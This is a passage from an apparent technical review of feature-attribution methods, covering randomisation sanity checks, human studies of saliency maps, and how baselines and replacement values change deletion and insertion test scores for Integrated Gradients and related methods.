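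*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) applies a newer version of this check to photographs, training a classifier to associate a white square in the corner with "automobile". The classifier was 98.0% accurate on test images with the square and 63.0% accurate on clean ones. On the marked images, the gradient map was brightest on the square 96% of the time. Grad-CAM, which weights the features of a late layer by their average gradients to produce a coarse heat map, peaked on the square 100% of the time. On clean images, Grad-CAM still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the gradient map.

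The textbook concludes that Grad-CAM is more trustworthy for detecting this shortcut. The check works because the person doing it already knows what the network has learned. Someone who didn't know about the square would see a highlight on an empty corner and might well dismiss the map as faulty.

### Comparing a trained network with a random one

Adebayo and colleagues proposed computing an attribution map, replacing the network's weights with random ones, and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. This test doesn't require knowing what the right map looks like.

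"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the output to the input. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back. A second test used networks trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

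The result for IG depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a correlation near zero for IG once the last layer was randomised.

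A linear model shows why, since each IG score is then a weight times the feature's difference from its baseline value. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this amount, which would violate completeness.) Suppose one pixel differs from its baseline value by 1 and another by 0.05, and each weight is randomly +1 or −1. The scores are then ±1 and ±0.05. If the map shows only absolute values, the first pixel is always 20 times brighter than the second, so the picture stays the same even though the weights are random.

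The difference x − x′ between the input and the baseline affects how an attribution map looks. With a black baseline, this difference is the photograph itself, while with a blurred baseline it is the photograph minus a blurred copy, which is a standard way to find edges. A blurred baseline can therefore give crisp outlines even for a linear model with random weights, so people who like crisp outlines may prefer it for reasons unrelated to the network.

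### When a good method fails the test

Sturmfels and colleagues built a counterexample to the randomisation test. They scattered noise across the whole of each digit image, instead of changing only the corner, and used the intensity of the noise to encode the digit. A trained network was over 99% accurate, while an untrained one was no better than guessing. Expected gradients produced maps that looked the same for both networks. By the test's logic, this makes the method unreliable, but it was right to highlight scattered pixels for the trained network because those pixels encoded the digit.

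The counterexample is artificial, as Sturmfels and colleagues admit, and people would normally run the test on unaltered data. The counterexample also relies on the two networks' maps looking alike. By completeness, the trained network's scores should sum to a large number for the correct digit, while the random network's scores probably wouldn't, so comparing the totals might have distinguished the networks. Still, nobody knows what an accurate network's map should look like for natural photographs, so a similar map from a random network doesn't prove that the method is bad.

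Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network and a trained one could both reasonably highlight it. They designed tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, they placed photographs from two groups of classes side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. The random network's map highlighted both photographs, while the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso. This was true even for guided backpropagation, which therefore passed the test. Their evidence consists of example maps, so it also depends on visual judgment, but the tasks at least have a known answer.

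Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Researchers often measure how similar two maps are with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, so a method that returns random noise would get nearly the best possible score.

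A faithful map may also stay similar when layers are randomised. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, that surface can't affect the output, whatever happens to the layers above. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, its logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so its map should not have changed much.

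They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map. This advice applies to baselines too. A single image of uniform noise leaves specks in a map, which could lower the map's similarity score without improving the explanation.

Hedström and colleagues have since proposed repaired versions of the test. One of them, which *REPEAT* (2024) adopts because the original can take a lot of computation, skips the gradual randomisation and measures only how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula, where Φ is the map, ξ is its complexity, f is the trained network and f_R is the random one:

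$$\frac{\xi(\Phi(x, f_R)) - \xi(\Phi(x, f))}{\xi(\Phi(x, f))}$$

If the complexity rises from 4 to 5, the score is 0.25. This score avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel, but it assumes that a trained network gives simpler maps than a random one. The digits with scattered noise violate that assumption, so expected gradients would probably fail this version too.

Two papers suggest that the repairs don't work for every method. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original test and two repaired versions to Grad-CAM on three kinds of image classifier. The scores were zero or very small however accurate the classifier was, and the paper concludes that none of the three tests suits Grad-CAM. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that LIME and KernelSHAP maps kept similar outlines after full randomisation, with a correlation of about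 0.86 on a measure of local edge directions, although the ranking of pixels changed a lot. Both methods score whole regions whose borders come from the photograph.

### Do the maps help people?

A better use of human judgement is to measure whether people who see the maps can predict what the network will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,150 participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photographs with the network's predictions, usually with attribution maps, and then predicted its output on seven new photographs without maps. Some participants saw no maps with the five photographs, and others saw maps that highlighted eye-catching areas without using the network.

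The first task involved a network that told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves that non-experts find hard to classify, and the third used two species of fox that the network often confused. In the last session, participants predicted the network's output correctly this often:

| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
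| Not based on the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| IG | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three sessions, IG's advantage over no map was statistically significant only for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps show which parts of an image affect the network's output but not which features it detects there, which is little help when both animals have similar ears and snouts. They also found that methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and may have been less useful.

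Other studies are no more encouraging:

- In a 50-person experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the maps correctly conveyed which of two concepts mattered more to a network 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.
- Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that maps taught people about some features the network used but gave very limited help in predicting its output.
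- Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found that maps helped people classify photographs no more than similar training examples did. On dog breeds, people shown the maps did worse with the network than the network did alone.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) asked participants to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers, some of which had deliberate faults. Participants saw each classifier's predictions alongside gradient, IG or SmoothGrad maps, and relied mostly on the predictions to decide whether to recommend it.

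Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 such studies. Maps sometimes helped, but they often had no effect or made people do worse. Maps helped more often when people had to judge the network than when they had to judge the image. The choice of attribution method and similar factors had surprisingly little effect.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each line A or B. The label depended on whether a short section of the line contained an added peak or valley. A heat map highlighted that section, but for some participants the researchers shifted the highlight so that it only partly covered the section. Each person practiced for 20 rounds with feedback, then made 20 predictions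 without feedback.

| Overlap with the right section | Correct predictions | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50%, so a highlight that was 70% right was almost useless. The difference between highlights that were 100% and 85% right was inconclusive. People's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the highlight was fully correct. This is a serious problem for choosing a baseline by asking people which map they find most helpful, because their answers may be least informative when the maps are wrong.

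Other recent studies measure different things. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts working with a model were right 81.7% of the time with attribution maps and 75% without, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09). *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students how much they trusted a model's classification after seeing a map, which measures opinion rather than understanding. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which class a heat map pointed to, and found that a correction to the maps made their answers more accurate.

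None of these experiments varied the baseline. They compared maps with no maps, one method with another, or different models and corrections. Baer and colleagues used no attribution method at all, so we can't tell from their results which baseline puts the highlight in the right place. Colin and colleagues estimate that their design costs about $50 per method and task, so testing IG with four baselines on all three tasks would cost only about $600. But if Müller is right that the choice of method matters little, the differences between baselines might be too small to detect with the roughly 30 participants per group that Colin and colleagues used.

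### What looking is good for

Looking at maps is a good way to find artefacts whose cause is already clear from the formula. Erion and colleagues put maps from IG with a black baseline next to maps from expected gradients and saw that IG left the black pixels dark. A person can recognise this problem without knowing which parts of the image the network uses.

Looking at attribution maps also helps catch mistakes in code. For example, a programmer may set the baseline to zero for a network in which zero means mid-grey. The completeness check won't reveal the mistake, but the map for an image with large black, grey and white areas will show it at once, because the grey area will be blank instead of the black one. Researchers also choose settings by eye, as LATEC, a large benchmark of attribution methods, did.

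A map can also suggest a hypothesis, which the user then has to test in some other way. For example, if the map highlights a corner of a digit, the network may be using that corner, and the user can test this by covering the corner and rerunning the network.

The main practical limit is time. Seven baselines, 2,000 photographs and six networks give 84,000 maps, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 230 hours. In practice, people look at a few. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that studies of game-playing agents typically draw maps for a single agent in a handful of situations. Someone who looks at so few maps could easily miss a shortcut that affects one photograph in a hundred.

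*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It divides each photograph into meaningful regions, such as "sky" or "dog", and lists the average score of each region in a table covering many photographs. The tables revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images, including some that hardly affected accuracy. However, the scores still depend on the baseline. With IG and a black baseline, a black dog would score close to zero in the table too.

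## Scoring baselines with deletion tests

A deletion test measures whether the pixels with the highest attributions matter to the network, which a viewer of the attribution map can only guess. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues developed an early version for colour photographs because researchers had no objective way to tell a good heat map from a bad one. Petsiuk and colleagues added an insertion test when they introduced RISE, as they wanted a score that doesn't depend on human judgement.

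### The procedure

A deletion test on one photograph has five steps:

1. Compute the attribution map and sort the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Run the network on the intact photograph and record its output for the class in question.
3. Give the next few pixels in the order, perhaps 1% of the image, the replacement value and run the network again.
4. Repeat step 3 until no original pixels are left.
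5. Plot the output against the share of pixels replaced and compute the area under the curve.

A small area means the output fell early, so the map put the right pixels first. The insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores the pixels in the same order. A large area is better in this test because it means a few pixels were enough to bring the prediction back.

Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion because blurring a small region hardly removes it: a good classifier can infer the missing details from the surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred copy of the photograph, since pixels revealed on a plain canvas can form a shape that the classifier mistakes for a balloon.

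A toy example shows how the order of deletion affects the area under the curve. Suppose four pixels contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a logit of 10, and replacing a pixel removes exactly its contribution. The areas below are fractions of the area under a curve that stays at 10.

| Order of deletion | Intact | 1 replaced | 2 replaced | 3 replaced | 4 replaced | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
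| Random (average) | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Least important first | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0.625 |

Deleting the least important pixels first tests the bottom of the ranking, and a larger area is better. Inserting the most important pixels first gives 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, which is the last row in reverse. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) explains that inserting the k most important pixels produces the same image as deleting all the others. The two tests therefore give the same area if both use the same replacement value and continue until every pixel has changed. Petsiuk and colleagues' versions differ because they use two replacement values. Gevaert and colleagues stop after replacing 15% of the pixels because the image looks less like a real photograph as more pixels are replaced.

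The random row is the control, which is needed because deletion in any order eventually destroys the prediction. A falling curve therefore means little unless you compare it with the curve for a random order. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) included this control in tests of several methods on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. On the VGG-16 network, IG with a black baseline did hardly better than random deletion, with an area of 0.222 against 0.227. On ResNet-34, IG did worse than random, with 0.425 against 0.356. In the insertion test, however, IG clearly beat the random order on both networks.

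### Ranking baselines

To rank baselines, a researcher changes only the baseline and keeps the network, the attribution method, the photographs and the replacement value fixed. Each baseline gives a different attribution map of each photograph, and so a different order of deletion. The baseline with the lowest average deletion curve, or the highest average insertion curve, ranks first. The ranking can change with the replacement value, so it holds only for the value used.

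These tests use only the order of the pixels. In the toy example, a map with scores of 400, 3, 2 and 1 would do as well as the correct one, although its scores add up to 406 instead of 10. Gevaert and colleagues describe a test called Sensitivity-n that does use the sizes of the scores. It removes random sets of n pixels and checks whether the sum of their scores rises and falls with the change in output.

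The sign of an attribution also affects the score. If a researcher ranks pixels by absolute value, which many attribution maps show as brightness, the test deletes early the pixels that strongly lowered the logit, and deleting them raises the output. A baseline that correctly finds such pixels would then get a worse score.

Deletion and insertion tests can also rank two maps in opposite orders. Suppose a network gives "goldfinch" a score of 1 for a photograph divided into a head, a wing and a background. Removing the head lowers the score to 0.5, and removing the wing lowers it only to 0.9. But the wing alone scores 0.4, while the head alone scores 0. A map that ranks the head first and the wing second does better on deletion, and a map that swaps them does better on insertion.

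Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between two closely related measures. One is how much the score drops when only the important features remain, and the other is how much it drops when those features are removed. They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't settle which comparisons should count, so whoever picks a measure has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. The same applies to baselines. A forecaster who uses a 2025 map as the baseline wants to know what distinguishes 2022 from 2025, and a test that replaces regions with a constant temperature doesn't measure that.

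Deletion and insertion tests also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found, in an experiment on 1,000 photographs, that making the maps finer improved the deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340. Deletion tests may therefore give an advantage to baselines that produce sharp maps, as blurred baselines tend to do around edges. The paper still treats deletion as the better test because it starts from the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one.

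### Inception V4 on 1,000 photographs

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines by eye and then ran deletion tests on them. They took 1,000 test photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly and computed an attribution map for each photograph and baseline, using 500 samples per map. They then deleted the top-ranked pixels, in one test by setting them to a mean value and in another by blurring them, and plotted the correct class's logit as a fraction of its original value. As a control, they deleted pixels in random order.

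The training-data and uniform baselines did better than most of the others with both kinds of replacement. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels. That baseline and test used the same blur width, 20, which Sturmfels and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

They were also concerned that deleting scattered pixels removes little information, because neighbouring pixels roughly reveal the deleted values. They therefore ran another test, which deletes a box around the attribution map's centre of mass. All the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise.

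Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that this happened because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. A short calculation supports this explanation. In a 300-by-300 map of random brightness, the bright and dark pixels balance out, so the centre of mass is almost always less than a pixel from the middle. The "random" control therefore deletes the middle of the photograph, where the goldfinch usually is. Random boxes would have been a fairer control.

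The centre of mass also hides most of the differences between baselines, because two baselines can highlight quite different pixels and still share a centre. It can also fall outside the object. If a photograph has a bird on each side, even a perfect map has its centre of mass in the gap between them, and the test deletes a box of sky. The similar scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that the baselines are equally good, and the top-ranked pixels give a more informative comparison.

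### Five tabular datasets

Haug and colleagues ran a similar comparison on tables in 2021:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Activity Recognition | 10,299 | 561 | which of six activities a person is doing |
| Fraud Detection | 50,000 | 30 | whether a card payment is fraudulent |
| Communities | 1,993 | 100 | whether a community has a high rate of violent crime |
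| Spambase | 4,601 | 57 | whether an email is spam |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | 11 | a defendant's risk of reoffending |

Haug and colleagues computed attributions with IG, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP. They applied KernelSHAP to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, and the other three methods to a neural network with one hidden layer. They chose such a small network because a deeper one might have smoothed over the noise used as the replacement value. For each baseline, they replaced a growing share of the top-ranked features with random noise and recorded the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model identifies.

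Uniform noise and the maximum distance baseline often failed to beat a random order. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-data baselines did better on average, but none was best in every case. On the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well. Haug and colleagues point out that a statistical procedure had already compressed the original payment details into 28 of the 30 features, with much of the information in the first few, so any reasonable ranking would place those features near the top.

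The fraud result also deserves little weight because one class makes up 99.8% of the data. A test set of 10,000 payments contains only about 20 from the other class, so a few changed predictions could change the F1 score for that class a lot.

The F1 score is also an odd choice for testing attributions because it measures whether the model is right, while an attribution explains the model's output even when it is wrong. If one feature causes the model to misclassify an email, a faithful method ranks that feature first. Deleting it then corrects the mistake and raises the F1 score, which counts against the baseline. Using the logit of the predicted class would have avoided this problem.

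### Why uniform noise did well on photographs and badly on tables

Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise did badly because it produces records unlike any real ones, and that the training-data and Gaussian baselines did well because they stay closer to the data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the uniform baseline was among the best for Inception V4, even though no photograph looks like uniform noise either. Haug and colleagues also attribute the Gaussian baseline's success to many natural quantities following a normal distribution. But their Gaussian baseline adds noise to the record being explained, so it stays near real data mainly because it starts from a real record.

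The range of the noise may matter more. Every pixel has the same range, 0 to 255, and photographs use most of it. In a table, one extreme record can stretch a column's range. Suppose a column's values mostly lie between −1 and 1, but one record has a value of 20. Uniform draws between −1 and 20 average 9.5, which is far from almost every record's value. If a linear model gives this column a weight of −0.1, the column's average score for a record with a value of 0 is −0.1 × (0 − 9.5) = 0.95. If another column has a weight of 0.5 and the record's value is 1 above the baseline's average, that column's average score is 0.5. The stretched column ranks first for nearly every record, although the model is five times as sensitive to the other column.

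Haug and colleagues could test this by drawing the noise between each column's 1st and 99th percentiles instead of its extremes. If the uniform baseline then matched the others, the outliers would explain the difference. Other differences between the experiments, including network depth, the F1 score and the replacement values, could also have contributed. The average of many uniform images is mid-grey, which may be close to the mean value that one of the photograph tests used as its replacement.

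### Three baselines and the DiffID score

The third experiment, from May 2026, is in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. It compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and scores them with DiffID, short for the difference between insertion and deletion. Yang and colleagues introduced this score because replaced pixels can lower the output simply by making the picture strange. For a share δ of the pixels, the formula is

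$$\psi(x, \delta) = F\big(\mathrm{Ins}(x, 1-\delta)\big) - F\big(\mathrm{Del}(x, \delta)\big)$$

The first term is the output when only the most important 1 − δ of the pixels are visible. The second is the output after deleting the most important δ. Yang and colleagues' text describes the second term as deleting the least important pixels, but that would make the two images identical and the score always zero. Both images have the same number of replaced pixels, so some of the damage cancels out when the terms are subtracted. Averaged over all values of δ, DiffID is the insertion area minus the deletion area. In the toy example it is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25. A random order scores zero on average, so DiffID needs no separate random-order control.

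Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the cancellation is only partial. With half the pixels replaced in each image, one might show an intact goldfinch on a plain background and the other a goldfinch-shaped hole in the foliage. The network may respond very differently to the two images, even though the replaced areas are the same size.

The scores for IG quoted earlier come from this experiment. The full results also cover Guided IG and the paper's own method, Spectral IG, which changes the path so that coarse structure appears before fine detail:

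| Baseline | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

IG's score nearly doubles when the baseline is a blurred copy of the input instead of an all-zero image. Spectral IG is much less sensitive to the baseline and has the best average score, but it comes second to Guided IG when the baseline is the average colour.

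The paper's main comparison uses a black (all-zero) baseline for IG, Guided IG and Spectral IG, which is the worst of the three baselines for IG. Spectral IG leads IG by 0.189 with the black baseline, but by only 0.010 with a blurred copy of the image. Changing IG's baseline from black to blurred raises its score by 0.147, more than three quarters of the 0.189 gap. Blur IG, which changes both the path and the baseline, scored 0.312 in the main comparison on the same network, close to the 0.304 of ordinary IG with a blurred baseline. Most of Blur IG's advantage over ordinary IG may therefore come from its baseline. A paper that proposes a new path should compare it with the old path using the best baseline for each.

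The choice of which output to explain can matter almost as much as the baseline. Explaining the logit instead of the probability lowered Spectral IG's DiffID in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by 0.129 on average. Anyone comparing baselines across papers needs to check that the attributions explain the same output.

### Equal samples, unequal accuracy

Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 samples for every map, but questioned whether this was fair. Expected gradients converges more slowly than IG, so 500 samples can be plenty for a black baseline but leave a lot of random error when baselines are drawn from the training data. In the one-feature ReLU example, matching the accuracy of 25 evenly spaced steps takes 625 random points. Random error reorders pixels with similar attributions, which can worsen the deletion score of a good baseline.

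The unfairness probably makes Sturmfels and colleagues' main result look weaker than it is. The training-data and uniform baselines did well despite their larger sampling error, so more samples would probably have increased their lead. The Gaussian baseline also had the larger error and may have done worse because of it.

Yang and colleagues matched the amount of computation more explicitly. IG used 20 steps from a black image, and expected gradients used 20 training images with one random point each. The results, as areas on the 50,000 photographs, were:

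| Baseline | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | ResNet-34 insertion | ResNet-34 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image (IG) | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Training images (expected gradients) | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| Similar training images (LPI) | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |
| None (plain gradient) | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |

Training images beat the black image on all four measures, which agrees with the result for Inception V4. The third row shows Yang and colleagues' own method, Local Path Integration (LPI), which groups the training images by the network's outputs and draws its baselines from the photograph's group. They report that LPI consistently outperforms the other methods, but the plain gradient, which uses no baseline, did much better in the deletion test on ResNet-34.

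Yang and colleagues also varied the number of gradients. The expected gradients method improved as the number increased, but LPI with 5 gradients did better than expected gradients with 20. They think additional samples help expected gradients because some happen to resemble the photograph. A simpler explanation is that averaging over more samples reduces random error, and both could be true. The count of 5 excludes the computation needed to run the network on the whole training set to form the groups. This computation is small per photograph when explaining thousands of photographs, but not when explaining only one.

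Whether it is fair to give each baseline equal computation depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital that can compute only 20 gradients per scan needs to know which baseline works best with 20. A researcher who wants to know which baseline is better regardless of computation should keep adding samples for each one until its score stops changing, even if one baseline needs 50 and another 5,000. Plotting the score against the number of gradients, as Yang and colleagues did, serves both purposes.

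### Comparing maps without deleting anything

Researchers can also compare the maps from two baselines directly. This involves no replacement value and no strange images. One common measure is Kendall's tau, which goes through every pair of features and checks whether both maps put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

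Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Four features form six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking reverses one pair and gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The Jaccard index compares only the top k features of each ranking. It divides the number of features that appear in both top-k lists by the number that appear in at least one. If two top-5 lists share four features, the index is 4/6, or 0.67.

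Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models in Depression*, used both measures to check whether their results depended on the baseline. Their brain recordings came from 140 people, half of whom had depression. They ran IG with 100 steps, averaged the absolute attributions over time and people, and ranked the 19 electrodes. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two baselines was high in all five rounds of cross-validation, and the Jaccard index varied little. They conclude that the main patterns were reasonably stable.

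The two baselines may have been too alike to test this. According to the methods section, they were the zeros and the Gaussian noise described earlier, although the results section mentions baselines specific to each person. Šarčević and Frid had already rescaled every electrode's signal to have a mean of zero, so the noise is centred on the all-zero baseline. For a linear model, averaging over enough of this noise would give the same attributions as using zeros. Averaging absolute values over thousands of segments could hide further differences. Using a recording from a healthy person as the second baseline would have been a stricter test.

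Agreement scores need a control, just as deletion scores do. Šarčević and Frid's methods section lists top-5, top-10 and top-15 comparisons of 19 electrodes. Two random top-5 lists have an average Jaccard index of about 0.15, but two top-15 lists must share at least 11 electrodes, so their index is always at least about 0.58.

Agreement between two maps shows whether a particular conclusion, such as which electrodes matter most, holds when the baseline changes. Even high agreement doesn't show that either map is faithful. A black baseline and a very dark grey one would give similar maps of the killer whale, and both would give its black back almost no attribution. Low agreement isn't necessarily a fault. The climate maps for the 1850–1880 and zero baselines differed because the two baselines suit different questions.

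Mamalakis and colleagues' warning about comparing methods with different baselines applies here too. Šarčević and Frid found a tau of 0.93 between IG and Grad-CAM, but only 0.36 to 0.44 between DeepSHAP and the other methods, and they attribute the gap to DeepSHAP's use of Shapley values. But DeepSHAP also had a different baseline, a set of 40 random training examples, which may explain the gap. Running IG with the same 40 examples would show whether it does.

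## Why deletion scores depend on the replacement value

Changing the replacement value can reverse the result of a deletion test, even for a linear model with two features. Let f = 4x₁ + x₂ and the input be (1, 3), so the output is 7. The test deletes the features one at a time, and the better order lowers the output sooner.

| Replacement values | Outputs if x₁ goes first | Outputs if x₂ goes first | Better order |
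|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7, 3, 0 | 7, 4, 0 | x₁ first |
| (1, 0) | 7, 7, 4 | 7, 4, 4 | x₂ first |

The rows differ only in the replacement value for x₁. In the second row, that value is 1, and x₁ is already 1, so deleting x₁ changes nothing.

IG from a baseline of (0, 0) scores the features 4 and 3, so it ranks x₁ first and wins the first test. From a baseline of (1, 0), it scores them 0 and 3, so it ranks x₂ first and wins the second. The same happens with any linear model. If feature i has weight wᵢ and replacement value rᵢ, deleting it lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), regardless of which features have already been deleted. The deletion curve is lowest when the features with the largest drops are deleted first. IG scores feature i as wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so when the baseline x′ equals the replacement value r, IG ranks the features in the best possible order.

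Expected gradients also tends to score best when the replacement values match its baseline. On a linear model, it gives the same scores as IG with the average of its baselines, so if those baselines are the training data, it scores best on a test that replaces features with their means. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, but Sturmfels and colleagues' blurred baseline did well in their blurring test, which is consistent with the pattern.

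### Features that already equal the replacement value

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, prove that part of this holds for every model. Let D(S) be the output after a test has deleted the features in S. If xᵢ = rᵢ, then

$$D(S \cup \{i\}) = D(S)$$

because the input is the same before and after the deletion. The feature can't affect the deletion score, or by the same argument the insertion score, however much the network relies on it.

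A matched test is therefore a poor check on a baseline, because both overlook pixels that already match the replacement value. IG with a black baseline gives the killer whale's black back a score of zero, and a test that paints pixels black can't detect the mistake. A map that correctly ranked the back first would even do worse, because its first deletions would change nothing. Hsieh and colleagues make the same point with a dark-coloured dog, and add that blur has a similar problem, because blurring an already blurry part of the photograph leaves it unchanged.

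They also measured the effect of matching on 100 handwritten digits, where 0 is black and 1 is white. IG and SHAP used a baseline of zero throughout, and only the replacement value of the insertion test changed. Higher areas are better:

| Replacement value | IG | SHAP | Expected gradients | Plain gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 803 | 657 | 450 | 393 | 121 |
| 0.25 | 424 | 413 | 341 | 294 | 79 |
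| 0.5 | 318 | 137 | 382 | 218 | 49 |
| 0.75 | 205 | 79 | 286 | 221 | 67 |
| 1 | 207 | 90 | 276 | 235 | 81 |

With a replacement value of 0, IG did much better than expected gradients and the plain gradient. With a value of 1, it did worse than both, and SHAP was hardly better than a random order. In the deletion test with that value, SHAP did worse than random. Results for expected gradients, which doesn't depend on a single baseline, varied much less. On ImageNet photographs, IG did better than expected gradients in the insertion test with values of 0 and 0.25, but worse with 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

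Hsieh and colleagues propose a test without a replacement value. It looks for the smallest change δ, confined to a set of features S, that makes the network predict a different class:

$$\epsilon_S = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that the class of } x + \delta \text{ differs from that of } x \text{, and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

A small ε means that the features in S matter. Black pixels can now count, because they can change like any others. The exact minimum is impractical to compute for a modern network, so an adversarial attack, an algorithm that searches for small changes that fool the network, provides an estimate. But this test measures which features could most easily change the prediction, not which ones produced it. That is closer to what the plain gradient measures, and the plain gradient did about as well as IG on the digits (91.7 against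 92.0; lower is better).

### Which methods win on a linear model

The plain gradient is at a disadvantage in ordinary deletion tests. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that on a linear model the product of weight and input always gives the best deletion order, while the weight alone may not. They argue that a test of contributions shouldn't grade the gradient, which measures sensitivity, and they don't conclude that the gradient is a bad explanation. But their claim about the product holds only if the test replaces features with zeros. In the opening example, the products are 4 and 3, which give the wrong order when the replacement values are (1, 0).

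In the first of their two propositions about linear models, Picard and colleagues state that gradient-times-input, IG from zero, occlusion and RISE all give the best order when the test replaces features with zeros. This is correct, because all four rank the features by wᵢxᵢ.

According to the second proposition, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best when the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted feature, but the proof has a sign error. The noise averages +0.5, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. In the opening example, the average outputs are 7, 9 and 9.5 if x₁ goes first, and 7, 7.5 and 9.5 if x₂ does. A lower curve is better in a deletion test, so the feature with the smallest weight should go first, and the plain gradient gives the worst order. The proposition would be true if the test subtracted the noise.

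It also describes adding noise to the deleted pixels, whereas their experiments replace those pixels with uniform noise. On a linear model, replacing a pixel this way lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5) on average, so IG with a mid-grey baseline would score best. These corrections don't change their broader conclusion that the best method depends on the replacement value, even on a linear model.

### Scattered pixels do extra damage

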